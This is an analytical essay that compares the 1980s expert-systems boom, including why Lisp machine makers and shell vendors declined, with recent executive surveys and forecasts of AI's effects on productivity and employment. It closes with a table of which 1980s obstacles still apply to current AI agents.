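The forecast for expert systems alone was still much too high. It put 1989 sales at $570 million, while Harmon estimated that American tool vendors earned about $105 million that year, including consulting. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, since Harmon left out consulting by ordinary software firms, which he guessed was worth more than $20 million. Ovum's estimates were about twice Harmon's, but even if Ovum was right, the forecast was nearly three times actual sales.

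By the forecasters' figures, spending on expert systems had roughly doubled every year, from $4 million in 1981 to $74 million in 1985. They expected growth to slow to about 42% a year by 1990, but Harmon's figures imply that vendors' income grew by only 19% in 1989. Estimates of current spending were no more reliable. The 1985 projection put spending at $145 million in 1986, far below even the lowest American estimate that Butler Cox quoted for that year.

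### Why the Lisp machine makers collapsed

Lisp machines were computers designed to run Lisp quickly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies with roots in MIT's AI laboratory, were the best-known makers, and Texas Instruments sold them too. Companies that wanted to build ambitious expert systems in the mid-1980s often bought them.

In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on more than twenty interviews and on press reports from the period, Phillips (1999) attributes the collapse of Lisp machine makers partly to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Makers of specialised computers have to pay for equally quick improvements while selling far fewer machines than their competitors. Suppose a Lisp machine runs an expert system four times as fast as an ordinary workstation at the same price, and ordinary workstations double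 in speed every two years. If the Lisp machine doesn't improve, workstations will match its speed in four years.

By early 1990, Harmon wrote, Symbolics was turning from hardware to software and Texas Instruments was keeping a low profile. He estimated that Lisp machines made up 20% of the hardware that companies used mainly for expert systems, but thought companies had bought most of these machines before 1989. Makers of ordinary computers were doing well selling to the same customers. Sun, which made workstations, attributed about 5% of its revenue to AI. So companies were still buying computers for AI, but they no longer needed "AI computers", which were the largest item in the 1985 forecast.

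Users could often move their programs to other machines. Nokia wrote its first version of NICAD, a system for designing industrial plants, with an expensive Lisp tool on a Symbolics machine. Developers later rewrote it in C, a more common language, for Sun workstations, and by 2002 it ran on Windows under another name. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins confirmed that most business users had built their systems on personal computers, so the collapse of the Lisp machine hardly affected them.

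Moving a program wasn't always possible, though. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of the pioneers' meeting, Fritz Kunze describes a Lisp program that planned supplies for the American army in the 1991 Gulf War. Kunze says the government disliked Lisp and tried for years to have it rewritten in C, but failed. He worked for a company that sold Lisp, so he had a reason to remember it this way.

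### Why the shell vendors lost their market

Companies that sold shells and other tools for building expert systems could rewrite their software to run on ordinary computers, but they had trouble keeping their early customers. Brad Allen of Inference, one of the four best-known American suppliers, recalled that his company was taking in a million dollars a month soon after it shipped its product. He called this "an illusion", because nearly all the buyers were early adopters, many of them with federal money. After exploring the technology, they decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

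An invented example shows how exploration can look like a growing market. Three hundred large companies are curious about expert systems. Each year for three years, 100 of them buy three copies of a tool to try it out. One company in ten then adopts the tool and buys five copies every year afterward.

| Year | Copies for trials | Copies for regular use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
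| 2 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Sales rise for three years and then fall by more than 60%, while regular use grows every year. In the third year, a newspaper reader would conclude that expert systems were succeeding, although nine companies in ten had tried them and moved on. A year later, the same reader would conclude that companies were abandoning the technology.

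Feigenbaum told the meeting that the suppliers had sold mainly to research groups inside companies. When they tried to sell to the departments that ran the main computer systems, they met "a giant wall". A manager at Shell thought he was mad for suggesting that the company put Lisp on its machines. These departments had good reason to be cautious, because a fault in a central system could cost a large company millions of dollars in a day.

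Falling prices also hurt vendors without hurting users. The most popular cheap tool, VP-Expert, doubled its sales in 1989 to about 60,000 copies in all, but it cost only $249 and shops often discounted it. Vendors' total revenue from small tools fell from $11 million to $6.5 million that year, which exaggerated the loss of interest. The number of copies sold, however, overstated business use, because many went to schools.

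Many suppliers also earned much of their money from consulting, and Phillips thinks they confused that business with selling software. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no extra cost, but a consultancy needs roughly twice as many people to do twice as much work. By 1990, Teknowledge and Carnegie Group had largely become custom software builders. Teknowledge survived, but a decade later it had only about 50 employees and $12 million in annual revenue.

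Even the vendors that looked strongest did not stay independent. In early 1990 Harmon thought that Aion and AI Corp, which both sold mainframe tools, were in the best position and would compete fiercely for years. According to Software Memories, they later merged under the name Trinzic, which another software company then absorbed. A customer who had chosen either tool because its maker looked safe would have dealt with three suppliers in a few years. The customer's expert system might have kept working throughout, or the customer might have dropped it because nobody wanted to pay for another upgrade.

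### Bad managers, scarce skills or hard knowledge?

The pioneers at the 2018 meeting disagreed about why the industry had declined. Feigenbaum thought AI had been too obscure in the early 1980s to attract the best managers, and IntelliCorp, one of his companies, went through as many as five chief executives. Phillips also blames inexperienced management and founders with an academic outlook. Peter Friedland, who had worked at IntelliCorp, said any of the companies might have survived with a chief executive as good as Larry Ellison of Oracle.

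This may explain why one supplier did worse than another, but it only weakly explains why they all declined. As Harmon pointed out, the people who sold tools for personal computers and mainframes were not academics, and their market faded at about the same time. The argument also can't explain why so many of the systems Gill studied fell into disuse at the companies that had bought or built them.

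Cheaper hardware is a similarly limited explanation. It accounts for the fall of the Lisp machine makers very well, but it should have helped everyone else, since customers could now build expert systems on computers they already owned.

A shortage of skilled people explains more. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who had advised Inference, recalled that customers who bought its powerful tool usually began by switching off the advanced features because they didn't understand them. What remained was often too limited to be worth the cost. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a successful project to help GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors, detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships before they went bankrupt. While the program was being tested, a dealership failed at a cost of $8 million. The team ran the program on the dealership's earlier accounts and found that it would have detected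 the problem about a year before the failure. But Brown added that such projects had needed people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford.

The shortage fits Gill's results too. If only a few people can build and change a system, the company is in trouble when they leave or when it hands the system to an ordinary maintenance team. But companies usually train more people when a skill becomes valuable. Their failure to train enough suggests that most expert systems were not worth the expense, or that training alone would not have solved the problem.

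Getting knowledge out of experts was difficult even for good engineers. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, a strong supporter of AI, what message he should take back to America. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." An expert may not know how she reaches a decision, and the knowledge changes after engineers record it. Digital could afford to keep revising XCON's rules because it processed so many orders, but most companies had no task that large.

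Rules could also be brittle, giving absurd answers to cases slightly outside those considered by the people who wrote them. A former Digital employee, commenting on Software Memories, says that expert systems for diagnosing computer network faults were brittle and far too slow in the mid-1990s. He worked for a competitor that used another method, so he is hardly neutral. His account doesn't necessarily contradict Gill, since a system can perform well on the narrow job its builders chose but fail when the company tries to extend it.

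The later history of "business rules" is the best evidence that acquiring knowledge was the main obstacle to a larger market for expert systems. Business rules software also applies if-then rules, and many of its vendors were former expert system companies. But its users mostly took the rules from manuals and regulations, not from interviews with experts. Harmon said that Wells Fargo, an American bank, once had about 300 people working on such rules. Companies were willing to invest in much the same technique when somebody had already written the knowledge down.

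Expert systems based on written documents still took work to maintain. Nokia built MATIAS to help a Finnish bank decide on farm loans. Most of its few thousand rules came from existing documents about loan policy and state subsidies. The bank used it in production, and Nurminen and colleagues thought it might still be in use in 2002. They also reported that so many rules were difficult to check and maintain.

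Harmon's explanation was that there had never been enough demand. Lenat and Friedland firmly disagreed, though they had helped to build or advise the companies and may have preferred to believe that a good market had existed. Demand also depends on cost. An insurer might gladly pay $50,000 for a system that advises on difficult claims, but not want it if it also needs two specialists to maintain it for as long as it runs. The expense of collecting and updating knowledge is therefore probably a large part of why demand was low.

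### What companies kept

The expert systems that survived were easy to miss. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, a literature review published in 1996, found published records of 440 systems in use. About 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986, so most came after the period of greatest excitement had begun, and many probably came after the Lisp machine makers were in trouble. Some of the systems had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds.

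The 440 systems have the same weakness as Gill's catalogue, because people seldom publish papers about systems that nobody uses. The papers also show that a system was in use when the paper was written, but not whether it lasted. If these systems survived at the rate Gill found, only about 150 would still have been thriving five years later. But most systems never appeared in print. Harmon estimated in early 1990 that several hundred larger expert systems and several thousand smaller ones were already in use.

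Several thousand expert systems could exist while most companies had none. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed British organisations and found that they used expert systems very little, and often in routine roles. By then, much of the industry that had first benefited from the fear of falling behind was gone, but the twelve senior managers they interviewed still broadly agreed that British firms might lose their competitive advantage if they didn't make better use of the technology.

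According to Harmon (2017), in *On the Path to Cognitive Computing*, most AI researchers had already turned from rules to other approaches by the end of the 1980s, because these seemed better able to learn. An executive who followed the research would have thought rules were obsolete just as many companies were putting their first systems into service. But a program that could learn was not obviously better for a company that needed to apply a fixed loan policy the same way every time.

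Gaines describes one expert system that did almost exactly what enthusiasts had promised. The drug company Eli Lilly built it to monitor fermentation tanks and reach the same conclusions as an experienced employee called Phil. Within weeks Phil was satisfied with it, and it saved him 40 hours a month. It alerted him or an assistant when it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. The staff named it "Phil in a box". Phil took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced employees. Lilly built the system with a tool from Gensym, a company founded in 1986. Gensym was still selling the tool in 2000, when the company's annual revenue was $36 million.

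Elsewhere the rules became one part of a larger program. Feigenbaum recalled that at a day-long tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s, some people from the database company Oracle said by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the technique into their own product. Neuron Data, another supplier of expert system tools, became Blaze Software and sold its rules technology for use in websites and business systems. Gaines calls this absorption the Michie effect, after the British AI pioneer Donald Michie, who observed that people stop regarding a method as intelligent once they understand how it works.

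Companies sometimes kept a system but dropped the part that made it an expert system. Nokia's program for designing radio circuits had rules for creating designs automatically and a screen where engineers could draw circuits. The rules proved too inflexible, but engineers were still using a rewritten version of the drawing screen more than ten years later.

The term "expert system" was also falling out of use. Harmon predicted in early 1990 that almost everyone would say "knowledge-based systems" by the end of the year, partly because few of the programs had ever done an expert's job. Gaines found that one large university library's collection of books with "expert systems" in the title grew fastest between 1986 and 1992, and that the library added few afterwards. Surveys from the later 1990s are therefore hard to interpret, because a bank whose software checked every loan against 2,000 rules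 could honestly have answered that it had no expert systems.

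## What executives expect from AI now, and what has been realised

Although surveys in the late 1990s may have undercounted expert systems, current surveys may overstate the importance of AI use. A firm can say that it uses AI because a few employees write emails with a chatbot, so the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of what it does for them. A more useful survey is *Firm Data on AI*, in which Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives how AI had affected productivity and employment at their own firms over the past three years, and what they expected over the next three.

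About nine in ten reported no effect so far on either. But on average, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so nobody can check these forecasts until about the end of 2028. An earlier forecast from one of the panels, and results published since, give some idea of how they might turn out.

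### The survey behind the forecasts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia put the same questions to panels of executives. For the American and British panels, recruiters telephone firms and confirm each executive's position before moving them to an online survey. Respondents are unpaid, which removes one reason to pose as an executive. Yotzov and colleagues cite research finding that impostors can account for up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups.

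The survey found that 69% of firms used AI, and 78% in the United States. A US Census Bureau survey put the American figure at only 18% in December 2025. Much of the gap comes from weighting. The Census Bureau's figure counts every firm once, while the American, British and German panels count a firm in proportion to its staff. According to TechInformed, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 26.6% of employment. Suppose 10% of these small firms use AI, and 90% of the larger ones. The share of firms using AI is then

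0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%,

but the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI is

0.266 × 10% + 0.734 × 90% = 69%.

So the survey's 69% is closer to a share of employees than a share of firms. A firm also counts as a user however little it uses AI. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

The forecasts differed a good deal between countries.

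| Country | Productivity, past three years | Productivity, next three years | Employment, past three years | Employment, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.2% to +0.3% | +2.3% | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | +0.2% to +0.3% | +1.9% | −0.1% | −1.4% |
| Germany | +0.2% to +0.3% | +0.9% | +0.1% | Smaller fall |
| Australia | +0.5% | +0.9% | +0.3% | Rises and falls roughly balance |
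| All four | +0.3% | +1.4% | About zero | −0.7% |

The average in the bottom row weights each country by its number of responses. More than two-fifths of the responses came from Germany and fewer than a fifth from the United States, so the more cautious German answers pull the average down. Weighting by the size of the four economies would bring the average much closer to the American figure.

### How the forecasts are distributed

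Executives did not give a number. They chose one of five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a smaller fall, or a fall of more than 5%. For productivity over the next three years, 60% chose no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one, which leaves about 3% who expected a fall. To calculate an average, the researchers counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%:

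0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% − 0.03 × 2.5% ≈ 1.4%.

More than half of the expected gain therefore comes from the 12% of firms that expected a large one. Their answers don't show how large, because an executive who expected 6% would have given the same answer as one who expected 50%. If these firms expected 20% on average, the overall forecast would be about 3%, twice the published figure.

The answer "no effect" causes a similar problem. An executive who thinks AI has raised productivity by half a per cent may well choose it, because the effect is too small to notice. If this were true of all the 89% who reported no effect on productivity so far, it would add

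0.89 × 0.5% ≈ 0.45%

to the realised gain, which is more than the whole 0.29% that Yotzov and colleagues calculated. The survey can show that most firms have seen nothing dramatic, but it can't distinguish a gain of 0.3% from one of 0.7%.

The 89% also includes firms that don't use AI. If the remaining 11% all used it, about one in six users had seen an effect on productivity. The 89% doesn't confirm the claim that 95% of organisations get nothing from generative AI, because the two figures measure different things.

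On employment, 63% of firms expected AI to have no effect, 18% expected a small fall, 8% a large fall and about one in ten an increase. Some answers seem inconsistent. British hotels and restaurants expected AI to cut their employment by 1.8%, one of the largest falls in any sector, but expected much smaller productivity gains than sectors such as information and communications. Productivity here means the volume of sales per employee, so if these firms cut staff by 1.8% and productivity rises by less than that, they will sell less. Their executives may have expected AI to shrink the business, but it seems more likely that they considered each question separately, or attributed to AI some cuts they were planning for other reasons.

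### Executives and employees

In December 2025, about 3,000 American employees answered the same questions. On average, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2%. The employees also expected a smaller productivity gain, 0.9% compared with the executives' 2.3%.

Unless the two samples represent very different employers, one group is wrong about the direction. Executives should know more about hiring plans because they make them. Employees may know more about whether the tools work for their own work. They also used AI slightly more than executives did, at about 1.8 hours a week.

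Employees might also overlook the kind of reduction executives expect. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which existing employees can easily miss. However, the researchers put this question only to those in a sixth of the British sample who expected a reduction, so perhaps a hundred firms answered it. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the official summary from NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper, applies the two-thirds figure to the whole four-country forecast.

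### How well these executives forecast other things

Yotzov and colleagues argue that the AI forecasts deserve some confidence because members of the American and British panels have forecast their own sales and employment accurately. One of their charts compares about 36,000 forecasts of sales growth with actual growth a year later, and shows that firms that expected faster growth usually grew faster.

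The forecasts were still too extreme. If one firm forecast growth 10 percentage points higher than another, its actual growth was on average only 4.9 points higher. For employment, the difference was 4.7 points. If the forecasts were calibrated, both differences would be 10 points. Careless answers could account for some of the gap, because a mistyped forecast of 40% has little to do with what the firm expects.

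Suppose the AI forecasts have the same fault and the average of 1.4% turns out to be right. Firms that expected a gain of 7.5% would then get

1.4% + 0.5 × (7.5% − 1.4%) ≈ 4.5%,

while firms that expected nothing would gain about 0.7%. The enthusiasts would be disappointed and the sceptics pleasantly surprised. That would matter a lot to a firm that had dismissed staff on the strength of the 7.5%.

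This track record can't show whether the average is too high or too low. The researchers also compare the growth firms reported with national statistics, but they first adjust the survey data to have the same average and variability as the official series. So the comparison shows that the survey rises and falls with the economy, but not whether firms are too optimistic on average.

Executives in the American panel normally estimate the likelihood of several outcomes, which a proper test of calibration requires. For the AI questions, they gave only a single answer. So in 2028 researchers will be able to check whether executives expected too much, but not whether those who felt certain had good reason to be.

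### What has happened to the British forecasts

Of the four panels, only the British one had included these questions before the survey of late 2025. It first included them between February and April 2025, so its oldest forecasts are now about halfway to their deadline. Newer results come from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a British technology adviser's commentary for business owners, gives the figures.

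| Survey round | AI's reported effect on productivity, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years | Expected effect on employment, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | Not given | +1.5% | −0.8% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | +0.2% to +0.3% | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Results published in November 2026 | About +0.5% | About +2.7% | Not given |

The Bank expressed the latest forecast as 0.9 percentage points a year, which comes to 2.7% over three years. Firms in that round still reported almost no effect on employment.

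If the 1.5% gain in the oldest forecast arrived at an even pace, AI would have added between 0.6% and 0.8% by the latest round, depending on whether that round took place in early summer or autumn. Firms reported 0.5%, including anything they gained before they made the forecast, so they are behind that pace but could still catch up. They may have expected most of the gain in the third year, after they had trained staff and connected AI to their other software. A clear miss would only show up in early 2028.

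Even then, the score would measure an executive's forecast against an executive's impression of the results. An executive who championed the spending might see a gain that a colleague would not.

Expectations have risen in each round while results have stayed small. The rise may be only because each round covers a later period. An executive who expects gains of 0.2% in 2025, 0.4% in 2026, 0.9% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028 would forecast 1.5% for the first three years and 2.5% for the last three without changing her mind. If executives did revise their forecasts upward twice in a row, it could mean that they keep underestimating AI, or that the excitement is growing. Calibrated forecasters would already have allowed for any change they could see coming, so their revisions should average zero over time.

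### Finance chiefs report larger gains

A survey of American finance chiefs could provide a test much sooner. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the respondents expected AI to raise output per worker by 3.0% in 2026, after the 1.8% they estimated for 2025. If the researchers ask again in early 2027, they can compare the 3.0% with the gain executives then report for 2026.

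The 1.8% gain is hard to reconcile with *Firm Data on AI*. Both surveys questioned senior American executives in late 2025, but the 1.8% was for a single year, whereas executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years. The surveys used different samples and questions, and the 1.8% figure gives small and large firms equal weight. Whatever the cause, the difference between the two results is larger than the 1.4% gain that executives in the four countries expect by late 2028, so it will be difficult to test that forecast with these surveys.

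Baslandze and colleagues calculated smaller gains from changes in revenue and jobs. For 2025, these were about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. These figures are closer to the British and American results in the other survey. For 2026, the same calculation implies a gain of more than 2% in the highly skilled services.

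The gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to develop new products or reach more customers, and cutting costs had less to do with them. The results of individual firms could therefore be a misleading guide to the economy. If a car insurer uses AI to answer enquiries faster and wins 1,000 customers from a competitor, its revenue per employee rises. The competitor's revenue per employee falls, but its chief executive probably won't report this as an effect of AI. A survey could then find gains at many firms even though the industry as a whole sells no more insurance.

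The firms' budgets are another reason to doubt the 3.0%. The median firm in the survey had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee. If a firm of this size raised output per worker by 3.0% without changing its staff, it would sell about $1.4 million more a year, roughly 40 times its planned AI spending. A cheap subscription can be a very good purchase, and the $35,000 may leave out the time staff spend learning to use it. The 3.0% is also an average, so a few firms with very high hopes could have raised it well above what the median firm expects. Still, most firms are spending so little that a large gain is not the obvious thing to expect.

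The two American surveys produced similar forecasts for jobs. The finance chiefs' answers, weighted to represent the economy, implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large companies and modest growth at small ones. The American executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected a fall of 1.2% over three years, or 0.4% a year. Finance chiefs also expected routine clerical jobs' share of employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years, so employment could change little overall but a lot for routine clerical workers.

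### AI in the national statistics

British productivity has picked up since early 2024, and the Bank of England considered AI as one of three possible explanations. Heaton reports that the Bank put AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago would now handle about one more. The Bank attributed most of the improvement to firms hiring fewer people. Some had kept spare staff in 2022 and 2023, when recruiting was difficult, but no longer do. Higher minimum wages and payroll taxes have also reduced the number of low-paid jobs.

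Productivity in the information and communications industry has risen, but not above its pre-pandemic average. If AI were already transforming productivity, this industry would be a likely place to see it first.

The Bank estimated that new AI activity accounted for just under a fifth of British economic growth since the start of 2026. It thought this mostly reflected the work of firms that develop and install AI, with little sign yet of broader gains among firms that use it. An executive who reads that AI is driving growth could easily mistake competitors' spending on AI for evidence that they are getting more done with it.

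National statistics are too imprecise to show clearly how much AI has raised productivity. The Bank of England notes that routine revisions to past data have just raised its estimate of British output by 0.5%, mainly because the economy grew faster between 2010 and 2019 than statisticians had thought. That increase is as large as the entire productivity gain that British firms attribute to three years of AI.

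American productivity also improved in 2024 and 2025. Some economists give AI part of the credit, but Baslandze and colleagues consider its role unclear.

Research on workers and workplaces has found small effects overall and larger ones for particular groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024. They also cite a 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, who estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16% in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be right if firms mostly adjust by hiring fewer beginners, since that would affect beginners well before it changed total employment much.

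### Surveys of optimism

Surveys by consultancies show more enthusiasm, partly because their questions are vaguer. AGCC (2026), a Scottish chamber of commerce, reports that 73% of British finance chiefs surveyed by Deloitte in July 2026 had become more optimistic over the past year that AI would improve their business's performance, up from 59% at the end of 2025 and 39% in the third quarter of 2024. Deloitte sells advice on AI, so it has a reason to publicise this result, though not necessarily to distort it.

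The 73% said only that they had become more optimistic, so no outcome could show that they were wrong. A finance chief who expected AI to add nothing last year and now expects it to add 0.1% has become more optimistic, while one who has expected 10% all along has not. Deloitte also found that 78% expected greater productivity and better performance over the next five years. That expectation is slightly easier to test, but most firms become somewhat more productive in five years with or without AI.

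Only 37% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to raise productivity at all. The Deloitte respondents had two more years for gains to appear, and people more readily agree that AI will improve business performance than that it will raise sales per employee. Gartner's finding that 44% of senior executives struggled to demonstrate a financial return from AI is more consistent with the cautious answers in *Firm Data on AI* than with Deloitte's. Gartner sells advice on this problem, but the executives had little to gain from admitting to it.

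### What AI can do and what executives think it can do

The surveys so far cover what executives expect from AI in their own firms. They contain little about what executives believe AI can do, which executives could overestimate or underestimate. The clearest evidence on these beliefs comes from the finance chiefs. The most common reason for not investing in AI in 2025, given by 42% of firms, was that the technology was still too immature. Another 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it.

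Any of the 42% who thought in late 2025 that AI could not draft a contract or write a working program were wrong, but any who meant that it made too many mistakes to process insurance claims unsupervised may have been right. The survey results don't separate these two groups, and probably few of these executives had tested a system on their own cases.

Since then the systems have improved quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

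A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half the time on work of that length, so a firm still has to check what it produces. That is often harder for an insurer than for a programmer, who can run a test. But an executive who rejected AI as immature in late 2025 was judging systems that could do much less than those on sale a year later.

The speed of this progress also makes three-year forecasts unusually difficult. At the present rate, the time horizon would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold, but nobody knows whether the rate will last. An executive who answered the survey in November 2025 was forecasting the effects of systems that mostly didn't exist yet, based on using existing ones for an hour and a half a week.

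### Is 1.4% a modest forecast?

For someone who works 40 hours a week, a productivity gain of 1.4% equals 34 minutes of extra work a week. That seems very little to expect by late 2028 from systems that can already do in minutes some tasks that take a skilled person a day.

Workers say they already save more time than this. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI saves workers the equivalent of 1.6% of all working hours, or 38 minutes in a 40-hour week. This would raise productivity by about 1.3% if workers used the saved time productively. The time savings are self-reported, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. But if they are even roughly right, firms could get most of the forecast gain by making better use of the time AI has already saved.

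The executives' forecasts are not especially low compared with economists' estimates. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), combined evidence on particular tasks with assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI. They projected productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries whose industries are highly exposed to AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite two other estimates. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected AI to raise European productivity by about 1.1% over five years, while Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs thought generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year in the United States for a decade.

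| Forecast | Gain per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States, upper estimate | 0.07 |
| IMF economists, Europe | 0.2 |
| Executives in four countries, late 2025 | 0.5 |
| American executives, late 2025 | 0.75 |
| British executives, latest round | 0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Briggs and Kodnani, United States | 1.5 |

The first two rows measure output relative to both labour and capital, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the range is very wide, and the executives' estimates fall near the middle. Most of the economists' estimates date from 2025 or earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI.

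A simple calculation shows where the disagreement comes from. A firm's gain is roughly the share of its work on which staff use AI, multiplied by the share of time AI saves on that work, multiplied by the share of the saved time that becomes extra output. For example,

20% × 20% × 35% = 1.4%.

Better AI should increase the first two numbers. If both double, the gain rises to 5.6%, and the forecast of 1.4% looks far too low. The third number depends on the firm. The car insurer can't sell more policies because its clerks have finished their claims by Thursday. It has to find them other work that customers will pay for, or employ fewer of them. German tax advisers were able to find other paid work because they had more clients than they could serve. If firms are slow to reorganise, even a very large improvement in AI could leave the gain close to 1.4% by 2028.

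According to Heaton, the Bank of England's staff around the country increasingly hear that firms can automate routine office work if they use AI skilfully and on a large enough scale. That suggests a small group of firms could gain far more than the survey's largest category allows for, while many others gain little.

The 60% of executives who expected AI to have no effect on productivity made the boldest forecast in the survey, although it probably didn't feel bold to them. Some will be right, because a firm that lays bricks or serves meals may find few uses for AI in three years. Others run offices where people write, calculate and answer enquiries. For AI to have no effect on productivity there by late 2028, employees would have to almost never use it, or the firm would have to make no use of the time it saved.

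## How far the expert systems record applies to current AI

Like current AI, expert systems impressed people in demonstrations, but most companies never came to rely on them. An executive who expects AI to have no effect could cite this history, but the comparison holds only where the causes of that outcome still apply.

| Cause of trouble in the 1980s | Status now | Situation with current AI |
|---|---|---|
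| People had to write the knowledge as rules | Mostly absent | Models learn from text, though firms still write instructions |
| Each system did one narrow job | Changed | Assistants are general, but most agents in use in 2025 were narrow |
| Rules needed constant revision | Changed | Staff check results and repair what model upgrades break |
| Few people could build a system | Mostly absent for buyers | Vendors employ the scarcest specialists |
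| Users avoided the systems | Weaker | Staff use assistants a lot, but may still resist systems that take over decisions |
| Systems did not fit existing software | Present | Old databases still limit what agents can do |
| Specialised hardware became obsolete | Changed | Buyers mostly rent computing power, so its owners carry the risk |
| Suppliers were small | Changed | Some suppliers are among the richest companies in the world |
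| Systems improved only when staff rewrote them | Mostly absent | Vendors keep releasing better models |

### Knowledge, scope and specialists

The biggest difference between expert systems and current AI is the source of their knowledge. Knowledge engineers spent months getting rules out of experts, while a current model has learned from an enormous amount of text before a customer ever uses it. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the two booms and notes that this knowledge is extensive and accessible but uncurated, so it may be inaccurate. The model's knowledge is also hard to inspect. When XCON made a mistake, an engineer could look for the faulty rule and change it, which is much harder to do with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

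Firms still have to write down some of their own knowledge. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular use or on trial. People had written the instructions for 79% of the agents, often with help from a model. But about half of the agents needed fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions, or roughly a page, whereas the expert system XCON had 6,200 rules.

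This study is the best evidence on several of the causes, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers found many of the teams through their own contacts and studied only agents that people were using, so the study leaves out projects that had already failed. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the strongest models in use were far weaker than those on sale now.

Expert systems often did such a small part of a professional's job that they hardly affected overall productivity. Senator's example is medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time. Current assistants cover much more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, and reports that staff used it for writing, planning, data analysis, legal work, finance and much else.

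The agents that Pan and colleagues studied were narrower than general assistants. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Among the surveyed agents, 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An executive who uses a general assistant every day could easily expect too much from an agent like this.

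General systems can also fail unexpectedly, as expert systems did on cases outside their rules. *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment with management consultants. On work beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those without it. Models can now do many tasks that were beyond them in 2023, but users still have to find out what the models can't do.

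Specialists are still scarce, but the shortage now mostly affects vendors. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) mentions reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. An insurer doesn't need such researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how vendors packaged machine learning so that programmers could use it with only a vague idea of how it works. Of Pan's 20 teams, 14 used models without training them further.

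### Upkeep, users and old software

Firms no longer revise thousands of rules, but they still have maintenance to do. Some of the teams in Pan's study kept old models running alongside new ones, because their instructions and tests depended on how a particular model behaved and an upgrade could break the agent. Checking results may be the largest part of the work. For 74% of the agents whose builders answered the question, people judged whether the results were correct.

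Suppose the car insurer's AI system drafts 1,000 claim assessments a week. Each draft saves a clerk 20 minutes but takes 8 minutes to check, so the insurer saves 333 hours and spends 133 on checking, a net gain of 200 hours. If the drafts become reliable enough for clerks to check only one in five, the net gain rises to about 307 hours.

A smaller insurer with 100 claims a week would gain a tenth as much but also do a tenth of the checking, whereas XCON's upkeep would have cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Better models should also reduce the cost of checking.

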